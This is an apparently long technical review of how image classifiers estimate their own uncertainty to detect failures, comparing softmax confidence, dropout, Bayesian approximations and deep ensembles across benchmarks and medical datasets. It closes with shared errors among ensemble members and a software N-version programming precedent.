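The last layer is one of two points where information about an input's unfamiliarity can be lost. Shin and Kim write this layer as $z = W\phi + b$, where $\phi$ is the network's final feature vector and $z$ is the vector of logits. ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512 features. With ten classes, the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit, so an input can be unusual in any of those directions without affecting MSP. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes relative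 to their normal spread, can detect such a change. Ray and Srivastava cite a study that attributes this distance's success at detecting anomalies to information that is not useful for classification.

The softmax also cancels the overall level of the logits. The maximum logit, $z_{\hat y}$, and the energy score, which uses $\log \sum_c e^{z_c}$, are simple alternatives that keep it. The logarithm of MSP is the maximum logit minus this log-sum-exp term, so MSP does not change when both rise by the same amount.

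*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) names another limitation of MSP, that it ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. The DOCTOR score uses the sum of the squared probabilities instead, so it treats (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) as more uncertain than (0.5, 0.5, 0), while MSP is 0.5 for both. If these probabilities are accurate, however, the predicted class is wrong half the time in either case, and by Chow's rule the two inputs should rank equally. DOCTOR can therefore improve on MSP only where the probabilities are inaccurate. With two classes, the two scores always give the same ranking.

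### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts to compare scores from the separate research fields on the same errors that users care about. They trained classifiers on six image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house-number digits (SVHN), wild animals photographed by automatic cameras (iWildCam), broad ImageNet categories (BREEDS) and tissue samples (CAMELYON). They tested the classifiers on familiar kinds of images and on three kinds of shift: new subtypes, hospitals or camera sites; 15 types of image corruption at five strengths; and classes missing from training.

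Jaeger and colleagues repeated the study with convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, and vision transformers, which process it as a sequence of patches. The transformers were pretrained on ImageNet. For Monte Carlo dropout, they ran each image through the network 50 times and summarised the outputs in several ways, including the MSP of the averaged probabilities and the mutual information.

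The table gives AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for the convolutional networks. Lower is better.

| Training set and test images | MSP | Dropout, averaged MSP | Dropout, mutual information | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 70.2 | 67.0 | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10, familiar | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.71 | 6.38 |
| SVHN, familiar | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.91 | 5.49 |
| iWildCam, familiar | 62.3 | 52.6 | 53.5 | 90.2 |
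| BREEDS, familiar | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.19 | 11.7 |
| CAMELYON, familiar | 10.1 | 6.93 | 7.40 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 94.0 |
| BREEDS, new subtypes | 175 | 173 | 176 | 188 |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 143 | 151 | 164 | 143 |
| CIFAR-10, unseen classes (SVHN) | 429 | 438 | 453 | 421 |

The two dropout columns give the cleanest comparison because both scores come from the same 50 passes and rank the same errors. Averaged MSP does better than mutual information in every row. The difference is large on CIFAR-100 (67.0 against 76.9), where mutual information also does worse than the MSP of a single pass.

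Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. Some methods do beat it on individual datasets. ConfidNet, an add-on that predicts the probability of the true class, has an AURC of 5.04 on familiar CAMELYON images, against 10.1 for MSP, and also does better on images from the new hospital. On familiar iWildCam images, however, its AURC is 143, against 62.3 for MSP.

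Softmax probabilities also do well on networks that have their own uncertainty score. Deep Gamblers, for example, trains a classifier with an extra output for abstaining. On CIFAR-100, that output has an AURC of 89.8, while averaged softmax probabilities from a network trained by the same method have an AURC of 66.3. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) cites a similar finding for other classifiers that learn when to abstain, and its method combines softmax probabilities with the learned abstention score.

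With vision transformers, averaged dropout predictions improve on MSP for five of the six familiar test sets, but at the new CAMELYON hospital their AURC is 304, against 62.5 for MSP. Accuracy there is 60.5 percent for the dropout network and 83.4 percent for the network used for MSP. The two networks were trained with different settings, so most of the AURC gap reflects the dropout network's poor accuracy at the new hospital.

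Monte Carlo dropout is the only Bayesian estimator in FD-Shifts. The benchmark includes no deep ensembles or Laplace approximation, so its conclusion does not cover them. The ImageNet benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues tests a much broader set of nineteen methods.

### Nine scores on medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues had already filled part of this gap in medical imaging. Six of their nine scores are MSP, DOCTOR, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of three networks, a Laplace approximation on the last layer, and SWAG, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to the weights that a network passes through during training. The other three are ConfidNet and two scores based on distances in feature space, TrustScore and DUQ.

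Every network was trained with dropout, which was left on at test time only for Monte Carlo dropout. Earlier studies had often compared Monte Carlo dropout with the MSP of a network trained without dropout, so differences in their results could come from either the training or the score.

The methods differ in how well they classify. The table gives accuracy on the first four datasets and AUROC for detecting the disease itself on the last two.

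| Dataset | Single network | Dropout | Laplace | SWAG | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs in abdominal CT scans | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.901 | 0.910 | 0.921 |
| Colon tissue | 0.838 | 0.832 | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.853 |
| Kidney cells | 0.663 | 0.664 | 0.663 | 0.670 | 0.682 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.792 | 0.742 |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.877 |
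| Diabetic eye disease | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.913 | 0.918 |

The ensembles classified better than the single network on all six datasets, but neither they nor any other method ranked errors consistently better. Bernhardt and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test on two more architectures, using only the scores that took little enough compute to re-run. A hospital could still prefer an ensemble because it classifies better.

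MSP's good performance is relative to other estimators. Its failure AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, far better than chance. But when Bernhardt and colleagues set the threshold so that 20 percent of correct predictions raised a false alarm, MSP still missed a very large share of errors on most datasets.

The study is also limited by its small ensemble of three networks and by its breast ultrasound dataset, which has only 780 images. A fifth of those were for testing, so at 74 percent accuracy there were about 40 errors to rank. TrustScore did well on some datasets but badly on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in feature space.

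### A rounding error that handicaps MSP

Some published comparisons understate how well MSP detects failures because of rounding. In the usual 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so MSP rounds to exactly 1 once the largest logit exceeds the others by about 17. All predictions past that threshold get the same score, and any errors among them tie with the correct predictions. In 64-bit arithmetic, the gap has to reach about 37 before this happens.

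Jaeger and colleagues noticed the rounding problem when they stored their logits at 16-bit precision to save disk space and MSP's results dropped. Returning to 32 bits did not fully fix it, because the vision transformer on CIFAR-10 assigns such high probabilities that 82 percent of its scores still rounded to 1.

| Precision | Scores that round to 1 (%) | Failure AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
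| 16-bit | 92.2 | 69.3 | 7.61 |
| 32-bit | 81.8 | 85.9 | 3.48 |
| 64-bit | 1.9 | 94.9 | 0.95 |

The network and its predictions are the same in all three rows, but the rounding is enough to reverse the comparison between MSP and the maximum logit. The maximum logit avoids this error because it is computed without the softmax. Its failure AUROC on the same task is 92.8, which appears seven points better than MSP in 32-bit arithmetic but is two points worse in 64-bit arithmetic.

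Changing from 32 to 64 bits made little difference on the convolutional networks, because their logits are less extreme. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax, or dividing them by a temperature first. Summing the probabilities of the classes other than the predicted one would also work, because floating-point formats can distinguish far smaller differences near 0 than near 1. If a paper reports an improvement over MSP on a modern transformer but does not mention precision, the result is worth checking.

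### Unseen classes

MSP is weakest on inputs that belong to none of the training classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel also proposed it for detecting these inputs, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with the term "out-of-distribution detection". Within a year, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which outperformed MSP on this task by a large margin by adding temperature scaling and a small change to the input.

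FD-Shifts shows a smaller gap between MSP and the maximum logit when the two scores come from matching classifiers. When the CIFAR-10 convolutional network was tested on house numbers, the AUROC for separating them from correctly classified photographs was 95.8 for MSP and 97.6 for the maximum logit. With CIFAR-100 photographs as the unseen classes, the figures were 91.7 and 92.9. The largest gap, 84.3 against 93.9, came from testing CIFAR-100 classifiers on TinyImageNet photographs. Those two classifiers differed in accuracy, so the choice of score does not explain the whole gap.

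Scores that beat MSP at detecting unseen classes often do worse than MSP on other inputs. On the CIFAR-100 vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance gets 94.7 and MSP 89.7 when the unseen classes come from TinyImageNet. On errors among familiar images, the Mahalanobis distance gets 83.0 and MSP 90.3, and on unseen subtypes of known classes, 57.6 and 81.8. Ray and Srivastava cite work by Xia and Bouganis that found the same trade-off in many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

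Mutual information mostly did not do well on unseen classes in FD-Shifts, though it should if it measures what a network has not learned. Across the 11 unseen-class tests with convolutional networks, expected entropy, the supposedly aleatoric part of the uncertainty, had the better AURC in eight, mutual information had the better AURC in two, and they tied in one.

One response is to distinguish between kinds of failure instead of using a single score for all of them. *FailSAE* (2026) trains an add-on network that sorts predictions into four groups: correct, wrong on a familiar input, wrong because the input is unfamiliar, and wrong because an attacker has altered the input. Training such a detector requires examples of each kind of failure.

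### Averaging and disagreement

Supporters of Bayesian methods can fairly object that when Jaeger and colleagues report that softmax baselines win, they count the MSP of averaged dropout predictions as one of those baselines. Averaging over weight settings is the central step of Bayesian prediction, so this baseline already includes part of the Bayesian gain. One minus the averaged MSP is also the averaged model's estimate of its chance of error, which is the quantity Chow's rule uses. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence against using mutual information to summarize dropout predictions than against dropout itself.

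The gain from averaging comes partly from better predictions. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, dropout lowered AURC from 93.0 to 81.4. Accuracy rose from 72.8 to 75.0 percent, while failure AUROC barely changed, from 86.5 to 86.6. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, accuracy rose from 47.4 to 48.8 percent and failure AUROC from 80.8 to 82.1.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found a similar contrast without changing any weights. For 14 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, averaging the confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image gave a failure AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for ordinary MSP. None of the scores based on how much the outputs changed between copies beat MSP. In a second group of 13 networks, where only the last layer was trained on CIFAR-10, averaging gave no gain (0.865 for both),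 and agreement between the labels predicted for the copies had an AUROC of 0.742.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The same question arises for vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with text. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a short description of each class, and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities. Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) tested several scores on CLIP in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*. One of them, BayesVLM, applies a Laplace approximation. Their own method fits a bell-shaped distribution to the image features of each class and averages the result with MSP. These are the failure AUROCs for one version of CLIP.

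| Dataset | MSP | BayesVLM | Class features with MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.7 | 79.4 | 87.5 |
| Flowers | 86.3 | 85.7 | 97.6 |
| Food | 87.1 | 86.1 | 92.6 |
| Satellite images | 63.3 | 61.5 | 96.4 |
| Textures | 77.0 | 73.8 | 91.1 |

MSP beats the Bayesian method on all five datasets but loses heavily to the class features, especially on satellite images. The class-feature method has the advantage of labelled training images from each dataset, while CLIP's own MSP needs none. With a larger CLIP model, ten images per class were enough for it to lead on ImageNet. Its advantage fades when the test images differ from the labelled ones. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers find especially hard, Lin and colleagues report 76.1 for MSP and 68.8 for their method.

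For conventional classifiers, Kalita and Singh recently compared uncertainty scores on four datasets, using four pretrained convolutional networks with a new last layer for each dataset. Average failure AUROC was 0.876 for MSP, 0.874 for the gap between the top two logits and 0.870 for entropy. The maximum logit averaged 0.804 and the energy score 0.784, so the scores that work well for detecting unseen classes again did poorly on ordinary errors.

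They mainly wanted to know whether a prediction that stays stable under small changes to the image is more likely to be right. They rotated each image by two degrees, brightened it, blurred it and altered it in three other mild ways, then combined the stability of the label and the confidence into one score. This score reached only 0.819 and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute as MSP.

Stability adds little to MSP because both depend on the gaps between the top logit and its rivals. Changing the image flips the label only if a rival logit overtakes the top one, and Kalita and Singh prove that this requires the gap between them to be no larger than $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance the logits move. Predictions with small gaps therefore flip most easily. Stability could still add something if the logits moved further for wrong predictions than for correct ones with the same gap, but they hardly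 did, and the distance they moved predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515.

This matters most for silent failures, where the network is confidently wrong. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.9, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, which is about chance. A confidently wrong network usually stays wrong when the image is changed slightly. The gap between the top two logits still had an AUROC of 0.773, though each run had only about 15 errors in this range.

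Deliberate attacks are an exception. When Kalita and Singh altered images just enough to mislead the networks, MSP tended to be higher for the altered images than for the originals. Its AUROC for detecting the attack was 0.37, compared with 0.83 for the consistency scores.

Small ensembles, with five separately trained last layers on top of one pretrained network, raised failure AUROC only from 0.851 to 0.854. All five members use the same features, so if a malignant lesion has the features of a benign one, every member gets the same misleading input. The members of a deep ensemble share no layers, so their predictions can differ more.

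## Deep ensembles

Each member of a deep ensemble learns its own features, so it may avoid a mistake that another makes. This can help with silent failures because averaging the members' outputs can improve both the prediction and its confidence score, and disagreement between members can serve as a separate score. Most of the measured benefit for error detection comes from the averaging.

### Building and scoring an ensemble

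*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed deep ensembles as an easier way to estimate uncertainty than Bayesian neural networks.

1. Choose an architecture and a number of members $M$. The recommended default is five.
2. Give each member its own random starting weights.
3. Train each member separately on the whole training set, shuffled in its own random order. The usual log loss is suitable because its expected value is lowest when the network outputs the true class probabilities.
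4. Run a new input through every member and average the softmax outputs to get $\bar p$.
5. Predict the class with the highest average probability.
6. Compute a score. MSP and predictive entropy need only $\bar p$, while mutual information also needs the members' separate outputs.

Suppose five members assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 that a skin lesion is malignant. The average is 0.6, so the ensemble predicts "malignant" with an MSP of 0.6. Predictive entropy is 0.97 bits and the members' entropies average 0.75 bits, so mutual information is the difference, 0.22 bits.

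The score depends on whether the MSP is taken before or after averaging. In this example, the members' MSPs are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.76. That overstates the support for "malignant", because the last two MSPs are for the other class. Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, report that taking the MSP of the averaged probabilities rejects errors better than averaging the members' separate scores.

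### Why the members disagree

Training adjusts a neural network's weights step by step to reduce the loss, which has many low points. The starting weights and the order of the examples determine which low point a training run reaches, so the ensemble's members usually end up at different ones.

Ensembles of decision trees often get their variety from bagging, which trains each member on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set. Such a sample contains about 63 percent of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, and that random initialization and shuffling the training data supplied enough variety.

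Ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 photographs. Average mutual information was 0.037 on familiar test images, 0.176 on heavily corrupted ones and 0.277 on house numbers, which belong to none of the training classes.

Starting every member from the same pretrained network removes much of this variety. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, explain that copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights tend to settle around the same low point of the loss. An ensemble of such copies still improves on a single copy, but the gain is much smaller than for networks trained from scratch. This is a serious limitation because many classifiers now start from a large pretrained model.

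### An approximate posterior or a spread between training runs

The Bayesian interpretation treats ensemble members as samples from the posterior. Averaging their predictions then approximates the Bayesian integral, and the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of member estimates epistemic uncertainty. But the training algorithm does not guarantee that members are sampled in proportion to their posterior probability, so this interpretation depends on how good the approximation is.

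Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as a non-Bayesian method. They pointed out that Bayesian averaging assumes one model in the family is true and gradually singles it out as data accumulate. An ensemble instead combines its members into a more powerful model, which may help when no single member could be right.

*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) tests making ensembles more Bayesian by replacing each member with a distribution over nearby weights. This improved small ensembles both at predicting on familiar data and at detecting unfamiliar inputs. With 10 or 20 members, it still improved detection but worsened predictions on familiar data. If ensembles worked well because they approximate the posterior, a fuller approximation should improve both prediction and detection.

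In the frequentist view, epistemic uncertainty is how much the prediction would change if someone repeated the whole experiment. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) formally separates the variation due to the training procedure from the variation due to the particular training set. An ordinary ensemble keeps the training set fixed, so it measures only the variation due to the procedure.

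Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much this leaves out. They imitated new training sets $D$ by giving the original examples random weights, and trained networks with several random seeds $s$ on each. If $p_{D,s}$ is one network's output, $\bar p_D$ the average over seeds for one training set, and $\bar p$ the average over everything, then mutual information splits into two parts:

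$$H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_{D,s}\,H(p_{D,s}) = \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_D\, H(\bar p_D)}_{\text{training data}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[H(\bar p_D) - \mathbb{E}_s\, H(p_{D,s})\big]}_{\text{random seeds}}.$$

For CIFAR-10, this required training 25 networks on each of 25 reweighted training sets, 625 in all. The table gives the data part and an ordinary ensemble's mutual information, each relative to the seed part.

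| Task | Data part | Ordinary ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions, 900 training images | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.88 |

The ensemble closely tracks the seed part of the variation, which is nearly all of it on CIFAR-10. Jain and Bates take this as a theoretical justification for ensembles. The justification is weakest for the skin lesions, where the data part, which the ensemble omits, is two thirds as large as the seed part. Users would also most want to know how much a prediction depends on the training examples when they are working with a small medical dataset.

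Both parts measure only variation, so neither includes an error that every training run makes. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrate this with an ensemble of ten regression networks. One region of their artificial data had almost no noise but a curve that was hard to learn. All the networks missed the curve in a similar way, so their disagreement stayed low and the error appeared in the ensemble's estimate of data noise instead. Disagreement also misses confident errors that all members of a classifier ensemble share.

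On the frequentist reading, disagreement therefore measures only part of epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds. They also note that variation between seeds persists even with unlimited data, which is hard to reconcile with defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data could remove. Jain and Bates suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would. Extra members stabilize the averaged prediction but don't make the members agree, so mutual information would not fall.

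### Better predictions and better rankings

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues judged their ensembles by accuracy, log loss, Brier score and behaviour on unknown classes, and found that they matched or beat Monte Carlo dropout. A larger test by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made ensembles a standard choice. They compared ensembles of ten networks with other methods on images, text, advertising records and genetic sequences. For the images, they used 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths each, which gave 80 corrupted test sets. The median Brier scores over those 80 sets are shown below, where lower is better.

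| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.733 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.726 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.667 |

Ensembles of five members achieved most of the gain, and adding more, up to 50, helped a little. Another approximate Bayesian method did better than ensembles on shifted handwritten digits, and dropout overtook ensembles on the most heavily altered advertising records.

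The Brier score combines accuracy, calibration and ranking, so these results don't show how much an ensemble improves ranking alone. Ovadia and colleagues found that differences in calibration largely explained the order of the methods on the advertising records. The ensemble's resolution, the component of the Brier score that reflects how well forecasts separate different cases, fell fastest as the records were altered more.

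The accuracy gain is well established. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Zamyatin and colleagues, accuracy rose from 94.1 percent for a single network to 95.2 percent for an ensemble, which removes nearly a fifth of the errors before any detector is applied. The evidence that ensembles rank errors better is more mixed. In the medical comparison described earlier, Bernhardt and colleagues found that ensembles of three networks classified better but did not consistently rank errors better.

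Zhou and colleagues separated ranking from accuracy more cleanly. They paired a large image classifier with a much smaller one and averaged their logits, with weights learned on validation data. In one version, the large network alone chose the label, and the pair's probability for that label served as the confidence score. The pair's score and the large network's own score thus had to rank the same errors. The full pair, which also chose the label, had a higher failure AUROC than the large network alone in almost all cases, and the fixed-label version confirmed that better accuracy did not account for the whole gain. The two networks had different architectures, so copies of a single architecture may gain less.

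Gains in abstention combine both effects. Xia and Bouganis compared one ResNet-50 with an ensemble of two on ImageNet, using MSP as the score. At a 5 percent error rate among accepted predictions, the single network answered 54.2 percent of inputs and the ensemble answered 57.5 percent. At 80 percent coverage, the ensemble lowered the error rate from 12.9 to 11.7 percent.

A good single-network method can nearly match a deep ensemble on familiar data. In *Courtroom Analogy* (2026), an ensemble of five networks reached 92.55 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and MoDEX, an evidential method that needs one pass, reached 92.46 percent. Their areas under the precision-recall curve for detecting misclassification were 99.32 and 99.18. In the *probly* (2026) benchmark, which covers a broader set of tasks, no single method is best, but deep ensembles are consistently among the best.

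None of these gains in error detection required using disagreement as the score. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) directly compares three scores from ensembles that classify thyroid lumps. Lower is better on both metrics.

| Score | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Variance between members | 0.036 | 0.026 |
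| Mutual information | 0.045 | 0.030 |

Mutual information was the worst of the three scores at ranking errors, by a larger margin than resampling the test cases could explain. It remained the study's main score, as chosen in advance, because it represents disagreement among the ensemble members.

A formula that Jain and Bates derive for large training sets suggests one reason. For two classes, if members' probabilities vary around $p$ with variance $v$, then mutual information in bits is approximately

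$$\frac{v}{2 \ln 2 \; p(1-p)}.$$

The denominator shrinks as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. For the same variance, mutual information is about five times higher at $p = 0.95$ than at $p = 0.5$. If these probabilities are accurate, the first prediction is wrong 5 percent of the time and the second is wrong half the time, so mutual information ranks them in the wrong order. Members' predictions usually vary less near 0 or 1, which partly offsets this effect.

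### Could one larger network do the same?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, accept that an ensemble improves on its individual members. But they argue that the fair comparison is with a single larger network of similar accuracy, and that an ensemble offers nothing such a network cannot.

They begin by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into disagreement and the members' average individual uncertainty. Let $U(p) = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. Then

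$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\sum_c \text{Var}_m(p_{m,c})}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m)}_{\text{average member}}.$$

Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images, but the difference almost vanished once the researchers held the members' individual uncertainty fixed. This suggests that disagreement is not a separate sign of unfamiliarity. Abe and colleagues conclude that one should not treat ensemble members as true samples from a posterior, because exact Bayesian inference would show more disagreement on shifted images even at the same individual uncertainty.

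Disagreement equals the members' average Brier score minus the Brier score of their averaged prediction. If two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 in a two-class problem, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The averaged prediction scores 0.18, so the disagreement is 0.08. It would still be 0.08 if the other class were true. Disagreement therefore guarantees that the ensemble scores better than its members do on average, but it does not indicate whether the ensemble's answer is right.

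Abe and colleagues then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. The ensemble and the wider network had the same Brier scores, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of its test set. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, and the correlation between their gains was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) prove a related result for simpler models that fit only a final layer on top of random features. When each member has more parameters than it needs to fit the data, an infinite ensemble of these models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model.

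Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 network, but this did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium or strong corruption. The larger network was still smaller than ten separate networks combined, so the test does not rule out that a single network as large as the ensemble could match it.

The reply from Xia and Bouganis is the most relevant to failure detection because they measured abstention at equal computation. They trained two families of efficient image networks at five sizes each, then compared pairs of same-size networks with single larger networks. The pairs were slightly worse at low computation and could be better at higher computation. Adding a second network reliably improved detection of unfamiliar inputs, while enlarging a single network sometimes did not.

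Ensembles can also have an advantage when data rather than computation is the limit. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes language models trained repeatedly on a fixed 200 million tokens (fragments of text). In the extrapolated trends, ensembles approach a significantly lower loss than a single model could reach by growing larger. The loss measures text prediction, so the result provides little evidence about error ranking, but it is evidence against treating model size and ensembling as interchangeable.

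Abe and colleagues call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network and acknowledge that it is not always easy to find a single network that matches an ensemble. Their results weaken the case for treating disagreement among the networks as a special signal, but not the case for averaging their predictions. The study compared familiar images with shifted ones and did not test whether disagreement separates errors from correct predictions.

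### What an ensemble costs and what cheaper versions lose

An ensemble of $M$ members needs $M$ times the storage and computation of a single network. Members can train and run in parallel if there is enough hardware. When Xia and Bouganis ran two ResNet-50 networks one after the other, the time per image on an ordinary processor rose from 40 to 84 milliseconds.

A cascade reduces the computation needed for prediction by running the second member only where it could change the decision to accept or abstain. Xia and Bouganis ran it on the 20 percent of inputs whose first score fell closest to the threshold. Coverage was 57.0 percent, compared with 57.5 percent for the full pair, and the cascade used about 20 percent more computation than a single network. The operator must fix the threshold in advance, because the cascade behaves like a single network at other points on the risk-coverage curve.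 The cascade also saves less computation when a distribution shift moves more inputs near the threshold, and it still requires training and storing both networks.

Other variants save storage and training by sharing weights. BatchEnsemble gives all members one weight matrix $W$ per layer and lets member $i$ rescale its rows and columns with two learned vectors:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate members need about 1.05 million weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need about 266,000. But the members can differ only by this rescaling. Zamyatin and colleagues compared the results on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs.

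| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC, house numbers | Mutual information, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1 | 0.034 | 0.893 | none |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6 | 0.021 | 0.884 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8 | 0.032 | 0.888 | 0.010 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2 | 0.007 | 0.924 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble performs like a single network, and its members hardly disagree. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the members' weights were almost identical. The method's inventors had reported better results with wider networks and several times as much training, so it may not fail this way at larger scale.

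Packed Ensembles, which divide one network into parallel subnetworks, also lost their advantage on a hard task. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Xia and Bouganis measured 53.7 percent coverage at 5 percent error, compared with 54.2 percent for the single network. The packed version used more than twice the computation. They suggest that ResNet-50 has too little spare capacity on ImageNet to divide.

Members of a shallow ensemble share every layer except the last one or last few, so they need little extra compute. Zhou and colleagues note that single networks sometimes beat shallow ensembles at abstention, which fits the small gain that Kalita and Singh found from five separate last layers. Snapshot ensembles, which Gillis and Trappenberg list among the efficient approximations, collect several members from one training run by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. This reduces the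 compute needed for training but not for prediction, since every saved network still has to run.

More promising results come from methods that keep the members distinct or copy their averaged output. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports that an ensemble built from a large pretrained model, which needs fewer computing resources than a deep ensemble, performed almost identically to one at abstention on CIFAR-100, though in a single run. Distillation trains one network to imitate an ensemble's predictions. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a student model one eighth of the ensemble's size kept 83 percent of the improvement in loss, but a single student has no separate members whose predictions can be compared. The pairs that Zhou and colleagues built add a small second network, which increases computation by about 10 to 20 percent.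 Because the two networks start from different pretrained weights, they avoid the shared starting point that limits ensembles of fine-tuned copies.

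## Confident errors that all ensemble members share

A deep ensemble detects failures by comparing its members' outputs on the same input, much as an aircraft compares readings from redundant instruments. Disagreement signals a possible error. If all members make the same mistake, which engineers call a common-mode error, their outputs agree and the error goes undetected.

Suppose an ensemble has five members and two classes, and each member is wrong on 5 percent of inputs. If the members err independently, the chance that all five are wrong on the same input is $0.05^5$, or about 3 in 10 million. Now suppose, for illustration, that one tenth of each member's errors have a cause that affects all five. All five are then wrong on at least $0.1 \times 0.05$ of inputs, or 5 in 1,000. A clinic that examines 10,000 lesions a year would expect a unanimous error about once in 300 years in the first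 case. In the second, it would expect at least 50 a year, even if the ensemble had more members.

Correlation can also be partial. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two components with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their errors:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

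If two ensemble members each have a 5 percent error rate and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25 percent of inputs. For yes-or-no answers, disagreement between them then exposes 95 percent of the first member's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 1.7 percent of inputs, and disagreement exposes only about two thirds of the first member's errors.

### A precedent from software

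Software engineers faced this problem long before deep ensembles. In N-version programming, an idea that dates from 1978, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system compares the outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that cheap code from language models has led people to experiment with the method again.

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on one million more.

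Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which some students did by computing the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. The common faults appeared at both universities, so shared teaching doesn't seem to explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that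 testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

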